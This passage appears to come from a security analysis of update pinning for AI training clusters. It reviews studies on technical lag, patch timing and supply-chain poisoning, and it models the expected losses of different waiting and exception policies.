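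Security fixes can introduce flaws too. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which fixes for old vulnerabilities had introduced new ones in 90% of the JavaScript projects examined. This is compatible with Li and Paxson's estimate that about 5% of security fixes cause other problems, because a project that has made 45 fixes, each with a 5% chance of causing a problem, has a 90% chance of at least one.

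A pinned cluster is therefore best off on an older version that still receives backports. When operators move the pin, they can check that old fixes are still present. Developers often don't supply a test for this. *PoCEvolve* found no test files in 70.2% of CVE patches. A source check for one missing line would have caught regreSSHion, so staff could keep a similarly short check, or a working exploit, for each critical flaw they have handled and run them all against every new release.

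## How far pinned software falls behind

A cluster can safely run an old version as long as somebody supplies backports for it. But when an urgent fix exists only in the newest release, how much code reviewers have to read depends largely on how far behind that release the cluster is. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues named this gap technical lag in 2017, and *Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt* (Panter and Eisty, 2026) reviews the research since then. Technical lag differs from technical debt, which developers take on when they knowingly write code that they will have to improve later. Lag grows even if nobody touches the system, because other people keep releasing new versions.

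### Measuring lag

The 2017 definition compares an installed system *D* with a standard *S*, package by package, and then combines the results:

*TechLag*(*D*, *S*) = *Agg*(*Lag*(*d₁*, *s₁*), *Lag*(*d₂*, *s₂*), …)

Here *dᵢ* is the installed version of package *i*, and *sᵢ* is the version in the standard. Anyone using the formula has to choose the standard, the *Lag* function and the *Agg* rule.

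Whether software counts as out of date can depend on whether it is compared with the developers' newest release or the vendor's list of updates. An Ubuntu 22.04 server with Ubuntu's latest build of OpenSSH 8.9p1 is years behind OpenSSH's newest release but fully up to date by Ubuntu's list. For a cluster that relies on backports, the vendor's list is better for finding missing fixes, while the developers' newest release is better for estimating how hard the next big upgrade will be.

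Researchers mostly use these lag functions:

- *Time lag* = today's date − the release date of the first version newer than the installed one
- *Version lag* = the number of versions newer than the installed one
- *Vulnerability lag* = known flaws in the installed version − known flaws in the standard

*On the evolution of technical lag in the npm package dependency network* (Decan, Mens and Constantinou, 2018) introduced this form of time lag. Other researchers count the days between the release of the installed version and the release of the newest one, which can give a very different result. Version 1.1.1 of commons-logging, a small Java library, came out in November 2007, and version 1.1.2 followed in March 2013. On the day 1.1.2 came out, a system using 1.1.1 had a time lag of zero by the first method and 1,937 days by the second.

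There are also several ways to summarize lag across packages. CHAOSS, a project that defines health measures for open-source software, describes libyears, the total number of years by which the packages are behind. Other tools report the mean or median, or list the packages from oldest to newest. Decan and colleagues use the largest lag among a package's dependencies. Another option is to count the outdated packages.

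### Three pinned packages

Suppose a cluster has pinned a text formatter, a parser that reads model files, and a web framework. The figures are invented.

| Package | Time lag | Version lag | Known flaws in pinned version | Known flaws in newest version | Vulnerability lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text formatter | 1,200 days | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model-file parser | 6 days | 1 | 1 critical | 0 | 1 |
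| Web framework | 180 days | 24 | 0 | 1 minor | −1 |

The formatter looks the most neglected, but it has no known flaw. The parser is less than a week behind, and a malicious model file could take control of it. If operators have time for only one update and choose by age, they will make the wrong choice, and their statistics will then make it look like a good one:

| Measure | Before | After updating the formatter | After updating the parser |
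|---|---|---|---|
| Total time lag | 1,386 days | 186 days | 1,380 days |
| Mean | 462 days | 62 days | 460 days |
| Median | 180 days | 6 days | 180 days |
| Largest | 1,200 days | 180 days | 1,200 days |
| Critical flaws | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Version lag would also mislead the operators, because it points to the web framework, whose developers release often. Even vulnerability lag would mislead them if they looked only at the total, because the framework's −1 cancels the parser's 1 and the cluster's total is zero while it has a critical flaw. The operators need to see the severity of each flaw and the package it affects.

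Vulnerability lag also depends on which flaws have been disclosed. The parser's lag might have been zero a week earlier, even though its code had the same flaw. A cluster running the newest version of everything has no lag, but it is still exposed to any flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

### Lag in npm, containers and Debian

Decan and colleagues measured lag in npm using a November 2017 copy of its records. After removing inactive and isolated packages, they had 120,084 packages and about 8 million dependencies. In a typical month, 24% of dependencies and 40% of package releases had some lag. From 2015 on, lagging releases were seven to nine months behind on average. A quarter of them were more than 284 days behind.

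Without regular maintenance, an exactly pinned cluster would fall behind faster than these packages, most of which accept a range of versions. The npm figures are also old. According to *Pinning Is Futile* (2025), npm developers have gradually moved toward pinning since 2020.

Container images inherit outdated software from the images they are built on, and updating a program inside a container image does not update its base. *On The Relation Between Outdated Docker Containers, Severity Vulnerabilities and Bugs* (Zerouali, Mens and colleagues, 2018) examined 7,380 Docker images based on Debian. A later summary, *On Security Measures for Containerized Applications Imaged with Docker* (2020), reports that one installed package in five was outdated and that nearly half of the vulnerabilities remained unfixed. Images with more outdated packages tended to have more vulnerabilities. Panter and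 Eisty cite a later study in which nearly 70% of popular images built on another image used an outdated version of it, with a median lag of 5.6 months.

Debian resembles a pinned cluster because each stable release keeps its packages at fixed versions and Debian's developers backport fixes. *Uncovering and Mitigating the Impact of Frozen Package Versions for Fixed-Release Linux* (2024) analysed 23,290 fixes across five Debian releases. On average, the fixed package arrived 147 days after the CVE, although 27.3% arrived before it. The average by release ranged from 65 days for bullseye to 213 for stretch.

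That is much slower than the 12-day median that West and Moore found for Ubuntu's OpenSSH backports. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a few very late fixes can raise an average without affecting a median, and OpenSSH probably gets more attention than most packages. Even so, operators probably shouldn't judge a vendor by how quickly it fixes its best-known programs.

### Outdated packages and known flaws

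*Measuring Dependency Freshness in Software Systems* (Cox, Bouwers and colleagues, 2015) covers 75 Java systems from 30 clients of a software consultancy. In these systems, 16.7% of dependencies were at the newest version, and 64.1% were more than a year behind. The researchers sorted each system's dependencies into risk groups, starting at 10, 16 and 22 missed versions, and gave the system one to five stars based on how many fell into the higher groups.

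Data were available to compare the ratings with known flaws for 71 systems. Of the 32 systems with one or two stars, 17 (53%) had a vulnerable dependency, compared with 8 of the 39 (21%) with three or more. The lower-rated systems were therefore about 2.6 times as likely to have one. The paper describes them as more than four times as likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

The link between outdated dependencies and known vulnerabilities is plausible but doesn't help much with individual decisions. Nearly half of the outdated systems had no known vulnerable dependency, while a fifth of the fresher ones did. The vulnerability data also left out some popular libraries, including Spring and Hibernate. *Measuring dependency freshness in software systems* (Cox, 2014), the thesis behind the paper, notes that a version can be too old to be affected by a newly found flaw, as later happened with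 regreSSHion. It also suggests that staying slightly behind can improve stability, because new features bring bugs that the next few small releases fix.

A larger study, *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye, 2025), looked at what each missed upgrade would have changed. It started with the 500 most widely used Java libraries and the packages that depended on them in May 2023. It counted a pin as stale if a newer version with the same major version number was already available when the package came out. Of 244,819 packages that used these libraries directly, 61% had at least one stale pin. The median stale pin was 370 days and seven versions behind.

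The stale pins corresponded to 46,365 different upgrades:

| Effect of the upgrade on known flaws | Upgrades | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change in number | 40,462 | 87.2% |
| Fewer | 4,576 | 9.9% |
| More | 1,327 | 2.9% |

Most missed upgrades therefore made no difference to the number of known flaws, even though the pins were typically a year old. Among the rest, upgrading was 3.45 times as likely to reduce that number as to increase it. This ratio probably overstates the benefit of upgrading somewhat. The study used an old snapshot to allow about 18 months for flaws to be discovered, but accidental flaws often stay hidden for several years, and there had been less time to find those in the newer versions.

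Developers also have a good reason to hesitate, because upgrades that remove flaws can break other software. Vikram and colleagues tested some of these upgrades with the test suites of other projects that used the same library. At least one project's tests failed after 458 (35%) of the 1,308 upgrades that had usable tests, even though none of these upgrades changed the major version number.

### Time to update and time to remediate

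Technical lag describes a system at one moment. Organisations often judge its maintainers by how long they take to adopt new versions (time to update) and versions that fix a flaw (time to remediate). *Characterizing Dependency Update Practice Of NPM, PyPI and Cargo Packages* (Rahman, Zahan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual calculation doesn't work when a package accepts a range of versions.

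Their example is express, a JavaScript web framework that uses a library called qs. Express 2.4.3 came out in July 2011 and accepted any version of qs from 0.0.6 up. Someone installing it in May 2024 would have received a version of qs released that month. Subtracting the qs release date from the express release date gives a time to update of −4,680 days, as if express had adopted that version almost 13 years before it existed.

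Rahman and colleagues instead divide the life of each dependency into periods in which neither package releases anything new. They then add up the periods in which the package would install an outdated version (time out of date). They do the same for periods in which it would install a vulnerable version although a fix exists (post-fix exposure time). Both measures are averages over a package's dependencies. They applied them to three registries, the last of which, Cargo, serves the programming language Rust:

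| Registry | Mean time out of date | Mean post-fix exposure time |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 109 days | 436 days |
| npm | 582 days | 962 days |
| Cargo | 166 days | 366 days |

The second column is higher because it covers only packages that had a fixable flaw in a dependency. For Cargo, that was just 313 packages.

Rahman and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.7 between the two measures and concluded that time out of date can stand in for the security measure. That conclusion seems too strong. Some correlation is built in, because a dependency can have an unused fix only while it is out of date. PyPI also ranks ahead of Cargo on general updates but behind it on updating vulnerable dependencies. Time out of date may be useful for comparing thousands of packages with little vulnerability data, but operators can't use it to decide which package to fix first.

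A cluster that pins exact versions can use the simpler measures, because each pin specifies one version and the build records show when nodes received it. The main risk is leaving out fixes that haven't been installed. Suppose operators installed three fixes after 3, 14 and 20 days, while a fourth is still missing after 200. The average for the installed fixes is about 12 days, which looks excellent but excludes the fourth. A report should list the missing fixes alongside that average, with how long each has been outstanding.

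### Why routine updates brought fixes sooner

In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared the ways Java projects receive fixes. They followed 832 CVEs from the original fix to the projects that used the vulnerable library. In the 1,677 cases where they could date a project's adoption of the fixed release, they checked whether the project was using Dependabot at the time.

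| Dependabot evidence at adoption | Cases | Median delay after the fixed release | More than 90 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 993 | 110.6 days | 52.9% |
| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 days | 46.9% |
| Regular version updates | 142 | 10.4 days | 31.0% |

Security updates were probably so much slower than regular version updates because they start later. Regular version updates propose a new release soon after it appears, whatever it contains, while security updates start only after somebody publishes an advisory. For about 82% of the CVEs with complete dates, the fixed release came out before the flaw appeared in the National Vulnerability Database, so projects that updated routinely could install the fix before most people knew they needed it.

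Most of the delay came before anyone proposed the update. In one of the two most common patterns, the proposal appeared a median of 105 days after disclosure and developers adopted it a median of zero days later. In the other, the medians were 57.5 and six days. Hasan and colleagues read a sample of 171 proposals and related discussions. Only 12 mentioned the vulnerability, and even after disclosure the fix usually arrived as part of ordinary maintenance.

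Suppose developers release a fix on 1 March and disclose the flaw on 1 April. A pinned cluster on the 20-day routine timetable has the fix on its last nodes by 21 March, so it needs no exception. A cluster that froze its image in January would face an emergency on 1 April, with several releases to review. The gap between fix and disclosure is often shorter. *PoCEvolve* reports a median of 18 days. With that gap, the routine rollout would be almost complete when the flaw became public, and operators would only need to speed up the last nodes.

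For 17.9% of the CVEs, disclosure came before a fixed release, so routine updating couldn't help in the meantime. For high-severity flaws in that group, the fixed release typically came about two months later. Projects on the newest version had no technical lag during that time, but they still needed compensating controls.

The comparison doesn't prove that switching on version updates would cut a project's delay from 110.6 days to 10.4. Projects that switch them on may also have better tests or more active maintainers, and might have been faster anyway. Hasan and colleagues did not adjust for such differences. They could date adoption for only 3.8% of the 44,450 combinations of flaw and project, so the results leave out projects that never updated, among others. The version-update group is also small, and some projects appear in the data more than once.

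One possible bias works in the other direction, because the researchers classified each case by the tools in place on the day of adoption. A project that ignored a fix for 500 days, then switched on version updates and installed it, counts as a very slow case for version updates. This may explain some of the 31% that were more than 90 days late. The study is good evidence that waiting for an advisory wastes time, but weaker evidence of how much time it wastes.

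Panter and Eisty point out that existing lag measures don't separate deliberate delay from neglect, and that no measure shows when a new release has become safe to adopt. Operators of a pinned cluster can tell deliberate delay from neglect themselves, because their timetable sets how long an update should take. If a package is 370 days behind the first release it missed, the routine process accounts for 20 of those days, including seven for the soak. The remaining 350 days need another explanation, such as a long training run or an incompatible driver.

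### AI clusters and isolated networks

The 18 studies that Panter and Eisty reviewed covered public software such as language registries, Linux distributions, containers and phone apps. None measured technical lag in a complete machine-learning stack, from GPU driver to Python library, or in an isolated or classified network. Operators of classified systems have little reason to publish such figures, since an attacker could use them to choose an exploit.

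The available evidence on AI software is indirect. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) looked for vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects on GitHub and found the most in TensorFlow, OpenCV, Ray and NNI. Some of TensorFlow's vulnerabilities came from general-purpose components, including the database SQLite, the download tool curl and libraries for reading images. The study counted vulnerabilities but did not measure how out of date the components were. It also warned that projects with fewer reported vulnerabilities, such as PyTorch, might simply disclose less.

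SemiAnalysis tested GPU clouds and found one shared cluster with software more than two years out of date, but one case isn't enough to tell what is typical. Packages published on PyPI are 109 days out of date on average. That figure is relevant to the Python layer of an AI cluster, but not to its drivers or firmware, and a laboratory may pin those packages for much longer.

A package manager inside an air-gapped cluster checks only the offline mirror. If the mirror holds nothing newer than the pinned versions, the package manager will report that everything is up to date. To measure their lag, operators need to compare their inventory with a list of releases from outside the cluster. They also need to record the list's date, because a month-old list can understate the lag by up to a month.

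### Code that never runs

All these measures count a vulnerable package even if the cluster never runs the vulnerable part. If the flaw in the model-file parser is in its support for an old format, and no program on the cluster opens files in that format, the vulnerability lag is still 1 but the danger may be close to zero.

Reachability analysis tries to identify such cases. A tool starts where a program receives input, follows each function to the functions it calls, including those in libraries, and checks whether any path leads to the flawed one. Hasan and colleagues recommend that update tools report reachability, but neither they nor the other lag studies described here measured it, so their figures can't show how much of the measured lag comes from unreachable code.

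The share could be large. Google's Log4Shell count fell by about half after Google removed packages that used only the harmless *log4j-api* component. Checking individual functions, rather than just components, would presumably have lowered the count further.

Operators should be cautious about postponing a fix just because the vulnerable code appears unreachable. Python programs often choose which function to call while running, so a tool that only reads the code can miss a path to the vulnerable function. Attackers can also use code that the developers never intended to call, as they did with the gadget classes in Log4Shell attacks.

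On nodes that run unreviewed jobs, operators need to assess kernel flaws separately from library flaws. A hostile job can request kernel services that the normal workload never uses, so a search based on approved programs would wrongly mark some kernel flaws as unreachable. A job that calls a vulnerable library directly usually gains only the privileges it already had. The main danger is that a more privileged program also uses the flawed function on data the job can supply. Any new program or setting can change this exposure, so operators need to repeat the analysis whenever they build a new node image.

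## How much exposure pinning costs and what it buys

Lag figures count the fixes a cluster is missing, not the break-ins the delay causes or the poisoned updates it keeps out. Nobody seems to have measured both effects for an isolated cluster. The closest evidence comes from a 2002 model of patch timing, a test of update habits against recorded attacks, and a simulation of pinning in JavaScript projects.

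### Waiting for a patch to prove itself

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, treated the timing of a patch as a choice between two costs. They were worried about patches that break things, not malicious ones. The longer a patch has been in use without complaints, the less likely it is to be bad. Meanwhile, the chance of a break-in rises as exploit tools spread. If installing the patch costs almost nothing, administrators should do it at the earliest time *t* when

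*F*(*t*) ≤ *C* × *B*(*t*)

Here *F*(*t*) is the chance that the patch has an unreported fault, *B*(*t*) is the chance that leaving the flaw open leads to a break-in, and *C* is the cost of a break-in divided by the cost of recovering from a bad patch.

To estimate *F*, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Vendors took a median of 17.5 days to announce the problem with a faulty patch, and the longest delay was 500 days. The curve of resolved problems bent at about 10 and 30 days after release, so they suggested patching at one of those points.

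They had no usable data for *B*, because too many victims never report attacks, and they told administrators to estimate it for their own sites. The 10-day and 30-day advice therefore comes from the fault curve alone. With only 20 bad patches in the sample, the bends in that curve could also be due to chance.

The formula is more useful to a cluster's operators than the dates. Suppose a break-in does 100 times as much harm as a bad patch (*C* = 100). A new patch with an 18% chance of a fault is then worth installing at once if leaving the flaw open carries more than a 0.18% chance of a break-in. For stolen weights, *C* would be far higher than 100, so the risk of an ordinary fault can hardly ever justify a long wait for a serious fix. But a poisoned patch can do as much harm as any other break-in, so *C* is 1 and operators have to compare the two probabilities directly.

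### Update habits against state-linked attackers

*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) supplied some of the missing data on attacks. Its database, built from more than 500 reports, covers over 350 campaigns between 2008 and January 2020. The campaigns were run by 86 "advanced persistent threats", organised groups, many linked to governments, that pursue chosen targets.

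At least one software flaw was involved in 162 of the campaigns. The researchers collected release dates for five Windows programs: Office 2016, Acrobat Reader, Flash Player, Adobe Air and the Java runtime. About 70 of the 162 campaigns (44%) involved flaws in these programs. The researchers then simulated the 12 years for imaginary organisations with different updating habits, and counted the campaigns that could have exploited a version each organisation was running at the time.

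- *Immediate*: install every release as soon as it comes out.
- *Planned*: install every release after a fixed delay.
- *Reactive*: change nothing until someone publishes a CVE for the installed version, then wait the same delay and install the first release without the flaw.

A cluster with a long soak resembles a planned updater, while one that keeps its pins until it needs a security fix resembles a reactive updater.

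Most reports gave only the month of an attack, so the researchers often couldn't tell whether an update or an attack came first. They calculated every result twice. When both fell in the same month, they assumed that the update came first in the optimistic version and that the attack came first in the pessimistic version.

| Strategy and delay | Updates in 12 years | Campaigns that could succeed, update first | Campaigns that could succeed, attack first | Odds relative to the best case |
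|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 360 | 22.2% | 58.3% | 1–4.9 |
| Planned, 1 month | 357 | 58.3% | 63.9% | 4.9–6.2 |
| Reactive, 1 month | 44 | 61.1% | 66.7% | 5.5–7.0 |
| Planned, 3 months | 350 | 72.2% | 75.0% | 9.1–10.5 |
| Reactive, 3 months | 44 | 73.6% | 76.4% | 9.8–11.3 |
| Planned, 7 months | 337 | 86.1% | 87.5% | 21.7–24.5 |
| Reactive, 7 months | 44 | 84.7% | 86.1% | 19.4–21.7 |

Readers who treat the odds ratios as ratios of probabilities will overestimate the differences. In the optimistic version, waiting a month multiplies the odds of a successful attack by 4.9 but the probability by only 2.6, from 22.2% to 58.3%.

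Long delays helped the attackers, but an organisation that needed a month to install an update gained very little by installing every release. With a one-month delay, the planned and reactive strategies had the same outcome for at least 90% of campaigns, and the reactive strategy needed about an eighth as many updates. Advance notice of unpublished flaws, which some companies sell, also helped little. It lowered the reactive strategy's optimistic figure from 61.1% to 58.3% with a one-month delay and made no difference with longer delays.

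The largest gap in the table is between the two figures for immediate updating, 22.2% and 58.3%. An organisation that patches in less than a month would fall somewhere between them, and monthly data can't narrow that down. This applies to both the 20-day routine timetable and the three-day exception, so the study can't show how much an exception gains over the routine process, although a gain of up to 36 percentage points would fit the data.

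These percentages apply only to an organisation that the attackers have already chosen, and they aren't annual risks. The researchers assumed that an attack works whenever the vulnerable version is installed and that each campaign continued until 2020, and they describe the probabilities as upper bounds. The five programs run on office computers, where attackers often deliver exploits by e-mail, so the figures don't apply directly to Linux nodes behind an air gap. The replay also counted only attacks through flaws in the five programs, so it left out the risk that any of the 360 releases the immediate updater installed was poisoned.

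### Pinning in 20,000 npm projects

In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner tested the effect of pinning on 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript and TypeScript projects from GitHub. They made a second copy of each that pinned all its direct dependencies, the packages that the project itself lists. They used an undocumented npm option to reconstruct what npm would have installed on past dates. They then compared the copies on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023, assuming that nobody maintained either copy in the meantime.

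| Average per project | Original | Pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies with a known vulnerability | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Dependency links that accept new versions automatically | 432 | 428 |

Pinning raised the number of known vulnerable dependencies by 27% but closed only 1% of the links through which a malicious update could arrive. The median project had no known vulnerable dependency with or without pinning, so a minority of projects account for the averages.

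Pinning closed so few links because most of a project's dependencies are indirect. The median GitHub project listed 11 packages for production use, and those brought in another 150. Pinning the 11 doesn't change the version ranges that any of these packages set for their own dependencies.

Pinning can backfire by making version conflicts more common. When two packages need different versions of a third, npm installs both, and each may bring in further packages. In the researchers' statistical model, pinning increases the number of open links in projects with more than 498 dependencies, which included 26% of the GitHub projects.

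This failure doesn't apply to a cluster with an offline mirror, because its lock files and image hashes fix indirect dependencies as well as direct ones, so no new version can enter automatically. He et al. recommend the same approach for applications, and 44% of the GitHub projects they studied already stored a lock file with their code.

The rise from 2.13 to 2.70 doesn't apply directly to clusters either, and the true increase could be smaller or larger. Operators who make routine updates and emergency exceptions should have fewer known vulnerable packages than a project nobody touches for a year. A neglected cluster could have more, because the simulated projects still received fixes to their indirect dependencies automatically, whereas a full freeze stops those too. The slow adoption of fixes in the Java data from Hasan and colleagues showed that neglect is common enough to worry about.

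A mirror protects a cluster only if someone controls its contents. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on major public mirrors of PyPI. Staff therefore need to check the cluster's own mirror against new malware warnings both before and after they sign a release.

### A model of both risks

None of the three studies weighs known flaws against poisoned updates. The earlier comparison of soak lengths did so for a single release. A simple model can extend it to a whole year, although most of its inputs have to be guesses. The expected loss per year is

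*Loss* = *f* × *r* × *E* × *D* + *m* × *S* × *D*

The first term covers known flaws and the second covers poisoned updates.

- *f* is the number of serious flaws disclosed each year that an attacker could reach in the cluster.
- *r* is the chance per day that someone breaks in through one of them.
- *E* is the exposure window in days. As long as *r* × *E* is small, it is roughly the chance of exploitation within that window.
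- *m* is the number of poisoned releases per year that the cluster would install if it never waited.
- *S* is the share of those releases still undetected when the cluster approves them.
- *D* is the damage from one break-in.

We compare three policies. With no wait, the cluster takes every release as soon as it appears and has it on all nodes within a day, so *E* is 1 and *S* is 100%. With a 30-day wait, *E* is 30, and outside users have 30 days to notice a poisoned release. The third policy keeps the 30-day wait for most releases but adds a two-day exception path for serious flaws, so anything that arrives as an urgent fix waits only about one day before staff sign it.

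Thirty days is a strict soak, more than four times the usual seven days.

| Illustrative input | Criminal attacker | State attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable serious flaws per year, *f* | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of a break-in per flaw per day, *r* | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Poisoned releases per year, *m* | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Share of those that arrive as urgent fixes | 10% | 50% |
| Undetected after 1 day | 12.2% | 99.5% |
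| Undetected after 30 days | 2.4% | 86.6% |
| Damage, *D* | $100 million | $1 billion |

Only the criminal's detection figures rest on a direct measurement. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen maintainer credentials. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, leaving 5, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The removal time of the last is unknown, so at most 1 of the 41 would have remained after 30 days.

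For the state attacker, the model assumes that malicious packages stay available for an average of 209 days before removal, a figure *Pinning Is Futile* cites from a 2020 study. If detection times follow an exponential distribution, *S* after *d* days is *e*^(−*d*/209). The average isn't specific to state attackers, so it is only a stand-in for an attacker who can hide a poisoned release for months.

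The poisoning rates are also guesses. Santos-Grueiro's census of npm malware advisories found 33 incidents in three and a half years, or about nine a year. Most would not have reached any particular cluster, because npm has more than three million packages. A rate of 0.2 a year means a criminal's poisoned release reaches this cluster once every five years on average.

A state attacker may be twice as likely as a criminal to use a published flaw. But suppose the state already has a working undisclosed flaw half the time, so patching the published one changes nothing in those cases. These two adjustments cancel out, so *r* is the same in both columns. The results exclude break-ins through undisclosed flaws, which add the same loss to every policy.

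| Expected loss, $ million per year | Known flaws | Poisoned updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Criminal attacker** | | | |
| No wait | 0.4 | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| 30-day wait | 12.0 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 30-day wait, 2-day exceptions | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| **State attacker** | | | |
| No wait | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| 30-day wait | 120 | 43 | 163 |
| 30-day wait, 2-day exceptions | 8 | 47 | 55 |

For example, the criminal's poisoned updates under the exception policy cost 0.2 × (90% × 2.4% + 10% × 12.2%) × $100 million, or about $0.7 million.

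Against the criminal, the exception path keeps nearly all the protection of the soak and removes most of the exposure it adds. Against the state attacker, waiting helps so little that a plain 30-day wait is the worst of the three policies, and the exception path is no better than installing everything at once.

The criminal's result for "no wait" is a worst case. A cluster that checked for new releases once a day would miss many of the malicious ones, because they would be published and removed between checks. Its loss could easily fall below the $12.5 million of the plain 30-day wait.

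A simpler alternative to the exception path is to wait one day after every release and have it on all nodes a day later. The cluster would then lose about $3.2 million a year to criminals, roughly twice the loss with the exception path, but nobody would have to decide which flaws are urgent. If staff using the exception path overlooked one of the four flaws each year and left it open for the full 30 days, their loss would rise to $4.3 million, and the one-day wait would be the better policy.

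### What review changes

So far the model has treated every release alike once its wait is over. In practice, staff spend some of the wait reviewing the code, which may be their only real defence against malicious code that stays hidden for months. Suppose full review stops 80% of the releases a state has poisoned and hurried review stops 50%, while a cluster that installs everything immediately has no time to review any. These percentages are invented, and may be too high given how well the attacker hid the xz backdoor.

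The results also depend on the kind of node. Nodes that run unreviewed experiments might have four reachable serious flaws a year, while enclave nodes, which run only reviewed software on screened data, might have one every five years.

| Expected loss to a state attacker, $ million per year | Experiment nodes (*f* = 4) | Enclave nodes (*f* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| No wait, no review | 54 | 50 |
| 30-day wait, full review | 129 | 15 |
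| 30-day wait, 2-day exceptions with hurried review | 25 | 17 |

On the experiment nodes, the exception path now costs less than half as much as installing everything at once. On the enclave nodes, it loses its advantage because so few flaws are reachable that closing them faster saves less than the hurried reviews cost. The $2 million difference is too small to mean much when the inputs are guesses, but the comparison supports letting enclaves wait for the full review when they can.

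### The case for updating by default

Supporters of fast updates can cite data on past attacks. In Di Tizio and colleagues' database, 119 of the 162 campaigns that exploited flaws used only flaws that were already public. Only five campaigns in the whole database involved a supply-chain compromise, the category that includes poisoned updates. On these numbers, a laboratory that delays every update makes a common kind of attack easier in order to guard against a rare one.

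That count probably understates poisoning, because it omits undiscovered cases and ends before investigators found the SolarWinds attack, in which a poisoned update let attackers into many organisations. It is also a poor guide to air-gapped networks, where published flaws would be harder to exploit. Even so, poisoned updates would have to be many times more common than reported to match the number of attacks that use published flaws.

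The argument is stronger if attackers are getting faster. In August 2026 the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy publicly proposed a fix for cohttp, a web library. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) reports that requests matching the exact bug appeared in a live server's logs within minutes, and that Madhavapeddy's own AI agents could also find the exploit from a rough idea of the bug. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, passed the account on as a sign that a rumour can now be enough to find an exploit.

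This is one person's experience with one library, and an attempted exploit isn't a break-in, but it suggests that *r* is rising. A higher *r* weakens the case for the plain 30-day wait most. With the criminal's other inputs unchanged, that policy becomes riskier than installing updates immediately once the daily chance of a break-in exceeds 0.17% per flaw. With the exception path, the chance would have to reach nearly 5% a day before installing everything immediately was safer.

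Beattie and colleagues anticipated Paterson's objection that a soak relies on other people installing early. They noted in 2002 that their advice to wait would become much less effective if everyone followed it. The objection matters more now that waiting is becoming the default. For example, the package manager pnpm has applied a one-day wait since version 11, according to Santos-Grueiro.

Many projects still update quickly. Tanaka and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which 56.2% of Dependabot update schedules were daily. But the 3.1-hour median comes from a period when few people waited to update, and it may not stay that low.

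Supporters of updating by default can accept a short delay before installing new releases. A universal one-day wait with automatic checks would have stopped 36 of Santos-Grueiro's 41 releases. It takes few resources to run and still works when staff misjudge which flaws are urgent or forget to move the pins.

### The case for strict pinning

Massacci and Di Tizio (2023), in *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same database. More than half of the campaigns used no software flaw, so updates could not have stopped them. For organisations that need a month to test a release, installing every release was no safer than waiting for a CVE before updating. Massacci and Di Tizio call the advice to keep everything up to date "security theatre" and argue for a "right to not update".

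They also complain that vendors mix security fixes with new features. When WhatsApp closed a flaw exploited by the spyware company NSO Group, it told users only that the update let them see stickers at full size. Customers who can't separate the fixes from the features have to accept both or neither.

Massacci and Di Tizio go too far when they conclude that software updates are not the answer to the need for more security. By their own count, 77% of the campaigns that exploited flaws used at least one that was already public. Their evidence is a good reason not to install every release, but it gives little reason to skip security fixes. Even the reactive organisation in their comparison made 44 updates.

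A weight enclave has better reasons to be strict about pinning. A poisoned update runs inside the enclave from the start, often with high privileges, whereas an attacker with a published exploit must first find a way in. Attackers first used about 40% of the exploited flaws in the database before the flaws were published, so no patching deadline would have stopped those first attacks.

Operators who install 44 releases instead of 357 can also review each one more closely, because the same reviewers can spend eight times as long on it. In the model, review is more important than waiting against a state attacker, so the extra time could matter a great deal.

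Skipping releases also gives other people more time to find a backdoor before the cluster installs it. Suppose an attacker adds one at a random point in the year and it survives an average of 209 days. A cluster that upgrades once a year would install it about 47% of the time, while one that upgrades to every release immediately would always install it.

This advantage, too, depends on backports. Without a backport, an urgent fix brings in a year's worth of skipped changes, which may include a backdoor, and leaves only two days to review them. A strictly pinned cluster that has no vendor support and puts off such upgrades ends up in the same position as the neglected project that He and colleagues simulated.

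### The inputs that decide

The value of waiting depends most on how long a poisoned release stays hidden. Without review or exceptions, a 30-day wait is better than no wait against the criminal if poisoned releases would otherwise reach the cluster more than about once every eight years. Against the state attacker, they would have to arrive almost once a year for the wait to be better, because most would still be undetected when it ended.

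Operators can estimate some of the inputs themselves. They can count the serious flaws in last year's advisories that untrusted people, programs or files could have reached on each kind of node. They can also measure their own exposure windows, and use practice releases to estimate how much their reviewers catch. These tests will probably overestimate what reviewers catch, because a state attacker would hide its changes more carefully.

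Nobody can measure how often a state will try to poison this cluster's software, so the choice of policy should hold up even if the estimate is wrong. On the experiment nodes, with the cost of review included, the exception path is the cheapest policy if a state's poisoned release arrives once in two years or once in 20. If one arrives only once in 200 years, installing every update immediately is cheaper, but by less than $1 million a year.

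The best choice for the enclave depends more heavily on this guess. There, the 30-day wait with full review is best if poisoned releases arrive more often than about once in 29 years, and the exception path is better if they are rarer. No one can tell which is true for a given laboratory, so its operators might do better to reduce the number of reachable flaws in the enclave. That makes waiting for a full review less risky, however often a state tries to poison an update.
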